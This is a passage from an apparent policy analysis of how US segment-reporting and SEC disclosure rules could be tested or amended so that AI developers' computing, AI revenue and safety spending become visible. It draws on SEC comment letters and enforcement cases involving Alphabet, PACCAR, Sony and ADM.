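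Early evidence partly supports her. Deloitte (2025) reviewed the first annual reports under the amendment from companies with calendar financial years, about 70% of the Fortune 500, and found that they differed in both the number and the kind of expenses they disclosed. KPMG's *Segment Reporting and DISE*, which also covers a later rule on breaking down income statement expenses, describes "great diversity", with some companies giving detail and others staying general. In December 2025 an SEC accountant told a conference that staff had found "missing or incomplete" disclosures, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Official Warns Against 'Incomplete' Business Unit Disclosure* (2025). His particular concern was how executives use their chosen profit measures.

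Even among the largest filers, AI companies can differ widely in how much of a segment's costs they report in a catch-all line. Alphabet's catch-all line for Google Cloud held about half of the segment's costs in 2025. Microsoft's two expense lines for each fiscal 2026 segment cover all of that segment's costs, so nothing remains for a catch-all line.

A segment note is better judged by whether any line isolates the cost an outsider wants to know, which for AI is computing, than by the size of its leftover costs. Neither Microsoft's note nor Alphabet's isolates computing. Microsoft reports no leftover costs, but it doesn't break down Intelligent Cloud's cost of revenue, which was more than twice the size of Alphabet's leftover costs.

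Still, the amendment improved disclosure. Before it, companies withheld total segment costs 88% of the time. Segment notes now show at least the costs a company chose to itemise and the amount left over. Companies must also disclose their CODM's position, so readers can see when the choice is unusual.

### The case for the integrated company

A company that reports one segment may be describing its business accurately. An AI developer typically trains one family of models and sells it in several forms, and training, the largest cost, serves all of them. The method used to split that cost between products can determine which product appears to make money.

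Suppose a developer earns $8 billion from subscriptions and $12 billion from selling access to its models. Running the models costs $3 billion for subscribers and $2 billion for the other customers, and training costs $10 billion.

| Method of dividing the $10 billion of training | Subscription profit | Model access profit | Total profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By revenue | $1 billion | $4 billion | $5 billion |
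| By cost of running the models | −$1 billion | $6 billion | $5 billion |

Both methods are reasonable, but subscriptions make a billion dollars under one and lose a billion under the other. Neither result would help the developer make decisions, because closing the subscription business wouldn't reduce training costs. If a regulator forced the company to publish segment profits, the company would report a number that nobody inside it believed.

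The 1976 standard required companies to divide operating expenses among segments even when they couldn't trace them to any one segment and didn't divide them internally. Statement 131 let companies publish the figures they used internally. Critics worried that managers would have a reason to distort these figures because investors would now see them. But managers also have a reason to keep them accurate, because they use them to make decisions. They have no such reason with figures they prepare only for a regulator.

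Cheng and Wang's results give the defence some support, since omissions did no measurable harm at well-run companies. But managers and outsiders don't always need the same figures. In Gee and Wiebe's (2025) survey, professional investors used segment profit mainly to value the company, so they wanted it to consist of income that is likely to continue. A regulator interested in AI safety would want different information from both managers and investors.

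The defence is strong against forcing a company to divide profit between products that share a model, but much weaker against asking for computing costs by purpose. Dividing those costs also takes judgment, but a company can do it without treating each purpose as a business. Anthropic plans its computing as a single pool and still estimated how much of one week's research computing went to safety.

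A company that says it is one integrated business should also be managed as one. If one team sets prices for every product and managers' bonuses depend on the whole company's results, reporting a single segment is probably accurate. But a company that bases the pay of its coding tool's head on the tool's own profit has already chosen a way to divide the shared costs, and would have to explain why its chief executive doesn't look at that profit.

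## How a regulator can test a company's segment claims

A company can defend almost any set of segments by describing the information its chief operating decision maker (CODM) receives, so a regulator has to check that description against the company's own documents. In the United States, the SEC is responsible for this.

### How an SEC review works

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the SEC to review every listed company's accounts at least once every three years. Staff compare the filing with what the company says elsewhere, such as on earnings calls, in letters to shareholders or in its organisation chart. If they find something inconsistent, they send a comment letter, usually asking for a reply within ten business days. The company can change its disclosure, promise to change it in later filings, or argue that no change is needed.

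A dispute can take several rounds, and staff may ask to see the reports the CODM receives. If staff aren't satisfied with the answers, they can tell the company to amend its accounts, or they can refer the case to the SEC's enforcement division, which can subpoena documents and bring charges.

The SEC publishes the letters on EDGAR no sooner than 20 business days after the review ends. Companies can ask the SEC to keep sensitive passages confidential and to return supplementary papers, so outsiders can read a company's argument but rarely see the evidence behind it.

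### Alphabet and YouTube

In 2017 Alphabet reported one large segment, Google, and combined its other businesses as Other Bets. YouTube was part of Google but had its own chief executive. In July, SEC staff asked whether YouTube was an operating segment. Alphabet (2017) replied in August that it wasn't, because the CODM, Alphabet's chief executive Larry Page, received operating results only for Google as a whole and did not divide resources among Google's products.

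After staff asked for more information, Alphabet explained in October that Page and the board received YouTube's revenue every quarter, and that Sundar Pichai, who then ran Google, received operating results for each product. So the profit figures that would have made YouTube look like a segment did exist, but they went to Pichai, one level below the CODM.

In November staff asked who could approve what, what the board saw, whether Pichai's pay depended on YouTube, and why Pichai wasn't part of the CODM when Google was nearly all of Alphabet. Alphabet answered on 15 December:

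- Page's regular reports contained no profit or expense figures for any Google product.
- The board had received planned operating results by product in January 2017, and Page had seen them beforehand. Alphabet argued that a once-a-year paper wasn't regular, and that Page had already approved Google's plan by then.
- Pichai's pay was not directly tied to any product.
- YouTube's chief executive reported to Pichai and had no regular contact with Page about results.

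Tubefilter (2018), which covers online video, reported the following February that the SEC was dropping the issue. Alphabet's answers are each plausible, and together they fit Topic 280. They also describe an official decision maker who knew less about the company's main products than the person who ran them.

In October 2019 the SEC (2019) turned to a different rule. Item 303 of Regulation S-K requires management to discuss whatever is material to understanding the company's results, regardless of who inside the company receives the figures. Staff pointed out that YouTube, mobile search and desktop search had different growth rates and margins. According to *Google parent Alphabet shared YouTube revenue after U.S. SEC request* (Dave, 2020), Alphabet agreed in December to publish YouTube's advertising revenue. It also offered to disclose the growth of its cloud revenue, though it did not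 think the rules required this. In February 2020 Alphabet published the first figures, which showed quarterly revenue of $4.7 billion for YouTube advertising and $2.6 billion for Google Cloud, but it did not publish profit for either.

Sundar Pichai, who had been receiving results by product, replaced Larry Page as Alphabet's chief executive in December 2019 and so became its chief operating decision maker (CODM). A year later Alphabet began to report Google Cloud as a segment, and investors learned that it had lost $5.6 billion in 2020. YouTube is still inside a larger segment, and Alphabet has never published YouTube's profit.

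According to the December 2017 letter, Page received capital expenditure figures for Google as a whole and for each Other Bet, and Alphabet's accounts at the time reported capital expenditure for both segments. The yearly plans that went to Pichai included capital expenditure targets for products such as Cloud, where they applied. Alphabet's current accounts don't break down capital expenditure by segment. SEC staff could reasonably ask whether Pichai still receives a figure for Google Cloud and how often, since Alphabet might argue again that a yearly plan isn't regular.

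### Amazon's choice in 2015

Amazon presented reporting Amazon Web Services (AWS) separately as its own choice. CRN's *Amazon To Break Out AWS Financials Starting In 2015* quotes Thomas Szkutak, then the finance chief, calling it "an appropriate way to look at our business in 2015". The Lincoln Daily News reported that the change had seemed unlikely until AWS reached 10% of Amazon's sales, and that some analysts estimated its share at 4%.

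But sales are only one of the three size tests. AWS supplied 7% of Amazon's sales in the first quarter of 2015. Its profit of $265 million exceeded the whole company's reported operating income of $255 million, although the AWS figure excluded share-based pay. If AWS already counted as an operating segment, the profit test would have made it reportable whatever its sales, as it did the invented laboratory.

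### Three enforcement cases

Sony owned a music company when it bought Columbia Pictures in 1989. Under the old segment rules, it reported the two as a single "entertainment" segment, although its auditors and its American finance officers preferred to report them separately. The music profits obscured the film studio's losses, which totaled about $967 million by March 1994. In November 1994, Sony wrote off $2.7 billion of goodwill from the purchase.

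In *In the Matter of Sony Corporation and Sumio Sano* (1998), the SEC faulted Sony for press releases and a management discussion that praised box-office successes and left out the losses. It did not rule that Sony's combined segment, which included the film business, broke the segment standard. Sony settled without admitting or denying the findings. It paid $1 million, hired an auditor to examine its next management discussion, and agreed to adopt the 1997 segment standard, which required it to report the film business separately.

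The SEC (2013) alleged that PACCAR, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, had wrongly reported trucks and spare parts as one segment from 2008 until late 2012. The combined segment made $25.9 million before tax in 2009. Internal papers from that year showed that, before certain shared costs, parts had made a profit of $542 million, while trucks and other businesses had lost $474 million.

The SEC relied on ordinary documents, which showed that PACCAR's parts division had its own headquarters, managers and internal accounts. The chief operating decision maker reviewed the division's profit contribution by region every month and helped approve its yearly capital budget. Slides for the board, titled "Earnings by Segment", listed trucks, parts and financial services separately. PACCAR had not charged many shared costs to parts, but the SEC did not accept that as a reason to leave the division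 out. The SEC would give the same answer to an AI company that says its laboratory can't be a segment because it shares data centres.

The SEC sent PACCAR its first comment letter in May 2009, four years before the lawsuit. PACCAR settled for $225,000, which also covered several unrelated accounting failures, according to the SEC. Its truck segment had sales of nearly $7 billion in 2009.

Archer-Daniels-Midland, a grain and food company, reported the right segments but moved profit between them. It told investors that its segments traded with each other at roughly market prices. When its Nutrition segment, which management promoted as a source of growth, was about to miss its targets, executives arranged for other segments to give it rebates. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Archer-Daniels-Midland Company, Vince Macciocchi, and Ray Young* (2026), the rebates totaled $4.7 million in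 2019, $20.7 million in 2021 and $9.1 million in 2022. The 2021 rebate raised Nutrition's profit growth from 17% to the promised 20%.

One executive worried that "rebate" sounded like a gift, and a colleague suggested "risk sharing". Bonus plans across ADM depended partly on Nutrition's profit, so managers in the segments that gave up money could gain from doing so. ADM disclosed an internal investigation in January 2024, and its shares fell 24% on the next trading day. It settled in January 2026 for $40 million, slightly more than it had moved between segments, without admitting or denying the findings. Fortune (2026) reported that a former finance chief, Vikram Luthar, still faced fraud charges.

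The SEC could bring a case against ADM because the company had falsely said that it charged market prices internally. Topic 280 has no rule on internal prices, so a company that charged an arbitrary price and explained its method might not break any rule. A regulator could still test an AI company's internal prices by comparing them with the per-token prices that developers publish for outside customers. If the company's laboratory charged its advertising unit ten times the public rate, the company would have to explain why.

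### Documents that would settle an AI laboratory's status

The table lists the evidence from the Alphabet and PACCAR cases on each of the three conditions for an operating segment: activities that may earn revenue, regular review by the CODM and separate financial information.

| Document | Evidence for a segment | Evidence against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts, price lists and internal charges | The laboratory charges customers or other units, or has an approved plan to do so | It gives its work to other units free |
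| CODM's monthly or quarterly reports | They show the laboratory's profit, loss or full cost | They include its cost only within cloud or total research |
| Budget reviews | The CODM sets its budget and checks spending against plan each quarter | The CODM approves one research total, which a lower manager divides |
| Compute allocation reports | The CODM decides how many chips it gets, after looking at its results | An infrastructure team assigns chips project by project |
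| Board papers | Regular slides show its results beside those of other businesses | One slide a year, or none |
| Bonus targets | Its head's bonus depends on its revenue, costs or profit | The bonus depends on company results or research milestones |
| Organisation chart | Its head reports to the CODM | Its head reports to the manager of cloud or research |

A reviewer should start with the contracts and price lists, because a laboratory that fails the revenue condition is not a segment. Suppose the invented company's chief executive receives figures on the laboratory's $15 billion loss every quarter, sets its budget and supervises its head directly. If the laboratory charges nobody and has no plan to, the company can still call it a research department. The regulator would then do better to press the company to report the $15 billion as a separate line among unallocated costs. If the board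 has approved a plan to sell access to the laboratory's models next year, the company's claim that it is only a research department is much weaker.

The other documents are more useful when they conflict with the CODM's reports. If those reports omit the laboratory's loss but the laboratory head's bonus depends on it, someone is calculating the loss and someone senior is using it. The reviewer should find out who set the bonus. If the chief executive did, he or she must have seen the loss at least once, and the company has to explain why that wasn't a regular review.

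Compute allocation reports are a new kind of evidence in these disputes. Hours of chip use are not financial information on their own, but multiplying them by an internal cost per hour gives the laboratory's largest expense. The reports may also show that the CODM could easily compute the cost of training, inference or safety work, which could bring that cost under the rule on significant expenses even if the laboratory isn't a segment.

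The regulator should ask for the reports themselves, not a description of them. In the published 2017 letters, SEC staff asked Alphabet to describe its reports, and Alphabet replied with a written description. PACCAR also described its accounting to staff, and the SEC later alleged that some of what it said about its loan losses was wrong. The request should cover the two years before the first letter, since a company can change its reports once it knows the regulator is asking. It should also include reports to managers one level below the CODM, because Alphabet's product profits appeared at that level.

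### Why the SEC may not get the figures

The penalties are too small to deter a large AI company. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so PACCAR's $225,000 penalty would have paid for about three minutes of it.

ADM paid much more because the SEC alleged fraud. A company that merely picks a convenient chief operating decision maker (CODM), and believes its reasons for the choice, is unlikely to face a similar penalty.

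The SEC also gives companies a lot of discretion, and when a review ends without a ruling, it remains largely unclear whether the company's disclosures were correct. In its 2019 letter to Alphabet, the SEC reminded the company that management stays responsible for its disclosures "notwithstanding any review, comments, action or absence of action by the staff". The SEC never ruled on whether Alphabet's segments in 2017 were right.

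Staff time is limited too. Buyouts and early retirements cut the SEC's workforce by about 15% in 2025, and reviewers need skills that few accountants have to understand how a company divides its computing. The SEC looks harder at new listings, however. *Post-mortem* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026) counted 56 comments in the SEC's first letter to SpaceX, against an average of 22 in a Deloitte sample of 50 recent offerings. A company that wants to sell shares also has a strong reason to answer quickly, because the SEC must first declare its registration effective. OpenAI's planned listing in 2027 is therefore a better opportunity to settle its segments than any later routine review.

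The largest obstacle is that the SEC's purpose is to protect investors, keep markets fair and help companies raise money. Its enforcement division is examining AI companies' disclosures, but *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026) links this to investors' fears of a bubble and of circular deals, in which AI companies fund each other's purchases. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* lists two kinds of fraud that the division is looking for, using AI to deceive people on social media and failing to properly disclose a company's own use of AI, but neither concerns how much a developer spends on safety.

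An SEC reviewer could ask about safety spending if it mattered to investors, but a few hundred million dollars seldom matters to investors in a company that spends tens of billions. The SEC has more power to act against a developer that makes a false claim about safety spending than against one that publishes no figure. If a developer told investors that a fifth of its computing went to safety, but its allocation reports showed 2%, the SEC could treat the claim as misleading.

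A separate AI regulator would have even less access to information than the SEC. It would see the SEC's letters only when the public does, and without new legal powers it could not demand the reports that a company's chief operating decision maker receives.

### What outsiders can learn from the letters

EDGAR labels SEC staff letters UPLOAD and company replies CORRESP, so a researcher can collect every published exchange with an AI company in an afternoon. The replies are often more informative than the accounts. In its 2017 letters, Alphabet named the reports that Page and Pichai received and described their frequency and contents. Its annual report included none of this information. A researcher can check a company's later filings against these replies and write to the SEC if they conflict.

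Researchers can also guess what SEC staff asked a company without waiting for the letters to be released. Usvyatsky and McKenna compared SpaceX's confidential draft with its public S-1 in May 2026 and treated the changes as likely responses to SEC questions. The letters, which the SEC released on 13 July, confirmed several of these guesses, including one about the useful lives of SpaceX's property and equipment, which include its chips. The method misses any question that the company answered without changing its filing. Usvyatsky and McKenna also considered whether SpaceX should give more detail about its AI segment.

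SOC Investment Group, which files shareholder proposals, was waiting for SpaceX's correspondence with SEC staff to see whether they had asked about write-downs, according to Bloomberg Tax's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. It has since filed proposals asking Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to report the revenue from their AI products, according to its page *Artificial Intelligence*. Such proposals usually don't bind the company even if they pass, and at Meta Mark Zuckerberg can vote them down alone. But Item 303 gives SEC staff grounds to ask a similar question. Amazon has announced that its AI business passed a run rate of $25 billion, and staff could ask, as they did with YouTube, why its management discussion doesn't give the revenue behind that figure.

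Anthropic's letters should be the next to appear. Its registration took effect on 18 November 2026, so the SEC can release them from about 17 December. The relevant passages would be any where SEC staff asked who Anthropic's CODM is and whether that person's regular reports separate training costs from the costs of serving customers.

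## Changing accounting standards and securities rules

SEC staff can make a company publish only the figures that the rules require. Six rule changes would add most of what is missing from AI companies' accounts.

| Change | Text to amend | Who could amend it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital expenditure by segment, whatever the CODM sees | Topic 280, paragraph 280-10-50-25 | FASB |
| Breakdown of large unallocated or other amounts | Topic 280, paragraphs 50-26A, 50-26B and 50-31 | FASB |
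| Fixed revenue line for AI products | Topic 280, paragraph 50-40 | FASB, or the SEC through Regulation S-K |
| Computing expense split by use | Topic 730, on research and development | FASB, or the SEC through Regulation S-K |
| Standard run rate | The SEC's 2020 guidance on performance metrics | SEC |
| Safety spending line | Regulation S-K, Item 101 | SEC |

Regulation S-K contains the SEC's rules for what companies disclose outside their financial statements. The SEC and the FASB both change their rules slowly, because they publish a proposal, take comments and then vote. The FASB began its project on segment expenses in 2017, proposed a standard in October 2022 and issued the final version in November 2023. Companies first applied it in their 2024 financial statements. At that pace, a change the FASB started in 2027 would first affect financial statements for 2034.

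### What the new expense rule will add

FASB's *Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses* (2024), known as ASU 2024-03, will require listed companies to break down the expense lines on their income statements. It applies to financial years beginning after 15 December 2026, and to quarterly reports a year later. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic will first apply it in their annual reports for 2027, due in early 2028. Microsoft and Oracle will follow that summer, in their annual reports for fiscal 2028.

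The rule covers five kinds of cost: purchases of inventory, employee pay, depreciation, amortisation of intangible assets, and a similar charge for oil and gas producers. If an expense line contains any of them, the company must give the amount of each and describe the rest in words. The breakdown is for the whole company, not each segment. Deloitte's *Frequently Asked Questions About ASU 2024-03 on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses* adds that companies may use reasonable estimates and leave out immaterial amounts.

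Suppose the invented company with four units spends $40 billion on research and development, of which its AI laboratory accounts for $15 billion. In billions of dollars, its costs might look like this:

| Research and development | Laboratory | Other units | What the company publishes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employee pay | 6 | 15 | 21 |
| Depreciation | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Everything else | 4 | 6 | 10 in total, described only in words |
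| Total | 15 | 25 | 40 |

The laboratory's computing costs $8 billion, of which $5 billion is depreciation on its chips and $3 billion is electricity and rented capacity, which falls under "everything else". The $8 billion total does not appear in the last column.

Computing isn't one of the five kinds of cost because the rule sorts costs by what the company bought, and companies get computing in several ways. A chip the company owns produces depreciation. So does a chip on a finance lease, according to EY (2024). Cloud contracts produce service fees and running any chip produces electricity bills, neither of which is among the five kinds.

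The rule should still make Anthropic's spending clearer. If the company's single line for computing and infrastructure includes depreciation, it will need a breakdown. That would roughly separate the cost of chips that Anthropic owns or holds on finance leases from the cost of computing that it buys as a service. If Anthropic reports research as a separate line, readers will also learn for the first time what it pays its research staff, but not how many of them work on safety. Chinese developers that use IFRS, such as Tencent and Zhipu, will have to give similar figures for pay and depreciation from 2027 under a new international standard, IFRS 18.

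### Capital expenditure by segment

Paragraph 280-10-50-25 makes a company disclose a segment's spending on long-lived assets only if its chief operating decision maker (CODM) gets the figure. Deleting that condition would be a very short edit. Suppose the invented company spends $64 billion on capital assets in a year, including $30 billion on chips for the laboratory. Its segment note would then show one of the following, in billions of dollars:

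| | Laboratory is its own segment | Laboratory is a group department | Laboratory is part of cloud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Cloud | 25 | 25 | 55 |
| AI laboratory | 30 | Not shown | Not shown |
| All other (devices) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Not in any segment | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Company total | 64 | 64 | 64 |

Even the middle column would help, because Topic 280 already requires a company to reconcile significant segment figures with its total, and a central pool of $30 billion would be hard to present as ordinary overhead. The third column offers an easy way to avoid the rule. The cloud unit runs the data centres, so the company could assign every chip to it, and readers would see only that cloud had become very expensive.

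Making companies assign each asset to the unit that uses it would close that gap, but it is also the expensive part. In 2019 the FASB studied with companies whether to require more information on segment assets. Companies replied that insurance, technology and other service businesses often don't allocate specific assets to segments, and the board turned to expenses instead, according to the explanation attached to FASB's *Improvements to Reportable Segment Disclosures* (2023). Technology companies were a reasonable exception in 2019, but by 2026 they were the companies whose assets investors most wanted to understand.

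Amazon and Alphabet already measure how much computing each segment uses, so companies of that size can do it. The FASB also requires companies to report long-lived assets by country unless doing so is impracticable, even if the CODM never sees them broken down that way. A segment rule could include the same exception, and a company that relied on it would have to say so.

### Large unallocated and other amounts

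Before the FASB adopted the current rule for segment expenses, it considered wider versions. One would have required companies to disclose every significant expense in a segment's profit, even if the CODM never received it. In the invented company, this would have split the cloud unit's $18 billion of "other segment items" into $11 billion of depreciation and $7 billion of electricity and rented capacity. The board rejected this version because companies would have had to prepare figures that nobody inside used, and because the board would have had to define the expense categories itself.

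Another version would have covered expenses regularly reported to the CODM for a segment, even when the company leaves them out of that segment's profit. The FASB rejected this too, because it thought the narrower rule would be easier to apply. This version seems the better candidate to revive, and it could be extended to cover any significant cost regularly reported to the CODM, inside a segment or not. The invented company would then have to publish its laboratory's $15 billion as a group cost if its chief executive regularly received that figure. Alphabet would likewise have to publish the cost of developing its general AI models if Sundar Pichai regularly receives it.

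This would cost little because the figure would already exist. The company could avoid it by no longer sending the chief executive the laboratory's costs, but the chief executive would then lose useful regular reports on a $15 billion loss. Withholding a figure in this way has almost no downside when it is a subtotal that someone else can keep.

A second amendment could require companies to break down in dollars any remainder above a tenth of a segment's costs, or explain why they can't. Cloud's $18 billion remainder is 45% of that unit's costs, well above the threshold. The company could respond by splitting the remainder into pieces with uninformative names, such as $7 billion of "site costs". When a few companies asked the FASB how detailed the description of the remainder had to be under the existing rules, the board left it to their judgment.

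Investors would probably support both amendments. The CFA Institute (2025), an association of investment professionals, told the FASB that its members' highest priorities for segment reporting included fuller reconciliations with the main accounts. One respondent to its survey asked for standard categories of unallocated cost. Christine Botosan, the FASB member who voted against the 2023 amendment, had also wanted companies to reconcile segment expenses. She argued that omitting this requirement had shifted the cost to investors, who would attempt the reconciliation with less information.

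### A fixed revenue line for AI

Companies now choose how to group their products when they report revenue. The FASB could name one group whose revenue every company must report if that revenue is large enough, or the SEC could require the figure in management's discussion of results.

Suppose the invented company's cloud unit earns $6 billion renting AI chips to other developers and $3 billion selling access to its own models, and its devices unit sells $1 billion of subscriptions to an AI assistant. None of these figures is visible today. A fixed line would show $10 billion, or $4 billion if it covered only income from the company's own models. But AI also chooses the advertisements that earn the advertising unit $200 billion. If the line covered every product that uses AI, it would show $210 billion, which would be uninformative because most of it would be advertising revenue. So the rule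 should cover only what customers pay for models and AI computing, and it should list the two separately.

The obvious way around the change is to bundle the assistant with other products. Accounting rules require a company to divide a bundle's price among the separate services it contains. But if the company concluded that its assistant was just a feature of the device subscription, there would be nothing to divide, and the $1 billion would not be shown separately. Microsoft would have to decide this each time it put Copilot into an office package. Auditors already make such judgments, so most of the cost of the change would come from disputes over borderline products.

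An AI revenue line would be harder to stretch than the industry categories in the 1976 rules, because companies would report it in addition to their segments, not in place of them. But the definition of AI revenue would quickly become outdated, and neither the FASB nor the SEC could rewrite it every year.

SEC staff may be able to obtain some disclosure of compute and safety spending without new rules, as they did with YouTube's advertising revenue. That took several months of letters, which is slow for one company but much faster than writing a new standard. One respondent to the CFA Institute's survey complained that Google had taken too long to separate YouTube and cloud from search.

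### Training, inference and other research

American standards already require companies to disclose their total research and development expense. A new paragraph in Topic 730 could require companies with large computing bills to divide that cost into training, inference and other research, wherever it appears in the accounts.

The invented laboratory's $8 billion of computing might consist of $3 billion for training the models it releases, $4 billion for experiments and $1 billion for testing finished models. The cloud unit spends $2 billion running those models for customers, and the advertising unit spends $3 billion running them to choose advertisements. The company would report $3 billion for training, $4 billion for other research and $6 billion for inference, which includes the laboratory's $1 billion of testing.

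This would be the most valuable of the six changes for a regulator who wants advance notice of more capable models, but also one of the easiest to manipulate. If the company spent $1 billion of the training cost on having the model attempt problems during training, it could call that inference and report $2 billion and $7 billion instead. Asking for computing by purpose would prevent this reclassification, but not disputes over idle time and shared machines.

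Oil companies have followed a comparable rule for decades. American accounting standards require large producers to disclose separately what they spend on acquiring land, exploring it and developing what they find, along with the results of their producing fields. An AI developer also explores, builds and then sells, although its stages overlap more. The oil and gas figures are supplementary information, which auditors don't have to audit in full. Figures on computing could be treated the same way, at least until companies and auditors had agreed on how to measure them.

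The FASB isn't close to writing such a rule. In May 2026 it discussed how to define research and development and what companies should disclose about it. Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Innovation Accounting Project Tabled for Now by US Board* (2026) reported that the board voted against adding a project, which could have covered the design and testing of AI tools. Deloitte's *FASB Holds May 13 Meeting* (2026) reported that the board made no decision and gave its staff suggestions for further research. The accounts differ on whether the board voted, but in both, no rule is under way. Investors haven't pushed hard for one either. The CFA Institute asked its members about more detailed reporting of research spending, which didn't make its list of the most wanted breakdowns.

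### A standard run rate

The invented company's AI business had $10 billion in revenue for the year, including $3.4 billion in the last quarter and $1.25 billion in December. It could announce a run rate of $13.6 billion by multiplying the quarter by four, or $15 billion by multiplying December by twelve. A standard definition of run rate might require companies to use the quarterly method, count revenue as their accounts define it, and state what the business includes.

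Defining the run rate would do little without the AI revenue line. If Amazon followed the definition and multiplied a quarter's AI revenue by four, readers still couldn't check the quarterly figure. With both changes, the run rate would add almost nothing, because readers could calculate it themselves.

Under the SEC's 2020 guidance, a company that uses a performance metric in its management discussion should define the metric and explain the calculation. The guidance doesn't set a formula, and OpenAI can ignore it because it isn't listed. Extending the guidance to press releases and investor calls would only require companies to add a footnote. If the rules set a formula, companies could avoid it by announcing a different metric, such as bookings or tokens, or by leaking the figure to a newspaper.

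The FASB considered a wider version of the idea, standard definitions for the financial indicators that companies publish alongside their accounts, and invited comments in late 2024. The American Bankers Association opposed it, arguing that readers already get what they need, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA raises concerns about proposed standardization of financial performance indicators* (2025). A committee of Texas accountants didn't think it a priority and could accept optional definitions for common measures, but opposed any for particular industries (TXCPA's *FASB Financial Key Performance Indicators for Business Entities Proposal* (2025)). Members of the CFA Institute wanted standard definitions, including industry ones. Deloitte's *FASB Holds June 24 Meeting* (2026) records that the board decided in June 2026 not to take up the project and dropped its research, which leaves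 the SEC as the remaining option.

IFRS 18 is stricter and will require companies to explain certain self-defined profit measures in the notes to their accounts. But the rule doesn't cover run rates, which count only revenue, so Zhipu or MiniMax could keep announcing them without a reconciliation.

### A safety line modelled on environmental costs

The existing rule closest to a safety spending line covers environmental compliance. Since 1973 the SEC has required companies to disclose the financial effects of complying with environmental law. The current version, in Item 101 of Regulation S-K, covers the material effects that government regulation may have on a company's capital expenditure, earnings and competitive position. Companies must include estimated capital expenditure on environmental control facilities for the current year, and for later periods where it is material.

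A version for AI could require companies to disclose the material effects of work done mainly to find, measure or reduce harm from their AI systems, including capital expenditure on computing reserved for that work. The hypothetical laboratory spends $250 million a year on its safety department. If it also reserved 2.5% of its $30 billion of new chips for safety research, it would report $750 million of capital expenditure on safety.

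If the SEC simply copied the text of the environmental rule, the new rule would miss most spending on safety, because it would cover only the cost of obeying the law and developers do most safety work voluntarily. It would cover the testing and theft protection that the European Union's AI Act requires from developers of the most capable models, but not their interpretability research.

It also covers only material amounts. The safety department's $250 million is about a quarter of one percent of the company's $97 billion profit before tax, and a lawyer would advise leaving it out. The SEC has solved this problem once, in its rule on environmental lawsuits. A company must disclose a case brought by a government if the penalty could reach $300,000, although it may choose a higher threshold of up to $1 million. Neither amount would be material to Microsoft. A safety rule would need a similar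 fixed threshold or would have to apply to every developer above a certain size.

Measuring the spending would not be prohibitively expensive for a company that already labels its computing jobs, and Anthropic did it for a week in July. Defining the spending would be harder, so a usable rule would require companies to report filters and security on separate lines.

The SEC adopted its environmental rule partly in response to the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which told federal agencies to consider the environment. No statute tells the SEC to consider AI safety, and even if one did, the SEC could still require only minimal disclosure. In 1979, a federal appeals court let the SEC keep its narrow environmental rule after an environmental group sued for much broader disclosure.

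### What the FASB is working on

The FASB's most relevant project is about how companies finance data centres. In April 2026 its chair, Richard Jones, added research on data infrastructure and on unconventional lending, and CFO Dive linked the move to scrutiny of deals such as Meta's in Louisiana. The board defines data infrastructure to include the data centres, their financing, how a company uses them and the related contracts. According to CFO Brew's *FASB is analyzing data center accounting trends* (2026), the depreciation period for servers is one possible focus. Accounting Today's *FASB adds projects on private credit, contractual sale restrictions, taxes* reported that the board's task force on narrow issues is also working on contracts to buy power and on companies' payments to their own customers.

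The second of these matters for AI because a company that sells computing to a developer often invests in that developer too. But a research project only monitors trends and collects opinions. It could lead to better disclosure of leases or the useful lives of servers, which would improve the capital expenditure figures, but nothing published suggests that it will address segment reporting.

In 2018 the FASB asked companies about two ways to limit how freely they merge segments, but it did not go ahead with either. One relied on a practical limit of ten reportable segments. The other would have applied the size tests before any merging, so the invented company could not have combined advertising with cloud, because each passes the tests on its own. Companies worried that they would lose natural groupings and end up with a large "all other" category of unrelated businesses. The FASB's investor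 committee was divided, and its members cared more about how companies identify segments than about how they merge them.

The FASB did not change that either, because it expected a deeper reform to take many more years and to affect other standards that use the same definition of a segment. Botosan warned in her dissent that a modest improvement would let the larger problems go unaddressed indefinitely, and so far she has been largely right.

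Investors have asked for more segment information every time the board has consulted them. The CFA Institute listed segment reporting among its top priorities in 2016, 2021 and 2025. Its latest survey should be read with some caution because the institute invited 24,931 members and received 212 responses, only 107 of them complete. Respondents also disagreed. One wanted companies to report capital expenditure for each segment and explain how they divided it, while another thought that anything forcing companies to redraw their segments was bad for analysts. Nobody in the published comments asked companies to disclose safety spending.

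A new chair may change the FASB's direction. *Hillary Salo named next FASB chair* (Cohn, 2026) reports that Salo, already a board member, takes over on 1 July 2027. The chair alone decides what goes on the research agenda, so a regulator or investor with a well-drafted request would benefit from sending it to her early.

### The SEC and less frequent reporting

The SEC is moving toward requiring less disclosure. In March 2025 it stopped defending its climate disclosure rule in court, a year after adopting it. In late 2025 its chairman, Paul Atkins, said the agency should base its disclosure rules on financial materiality. That standard would rule out most of what an AI safety regulator wants. In 2026 the agency proposed letting listed companies report twice a year instead of every quarter.

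Half-yearly reports would hurt people tracking AI more than most readers of accounts, because the figures change so fast. SpaceX's AI segment spent $7.7 billion on capital assets in the first quarter of 2026 and $15.8 billion in the second. A half-year report would have shown only the $23.5 billion total, hiding the doubling. Anthropic's swing from profit to operating loss in the third quarter would have been hidden in the annual figures. Some companies would no doubt keep publishing quarterly press releases, but these don't have to include a segment note. The FASB's extension of segment expenses to quarterly reports would lose much of its value, and so would the quarterly part of ASU 2024-03.

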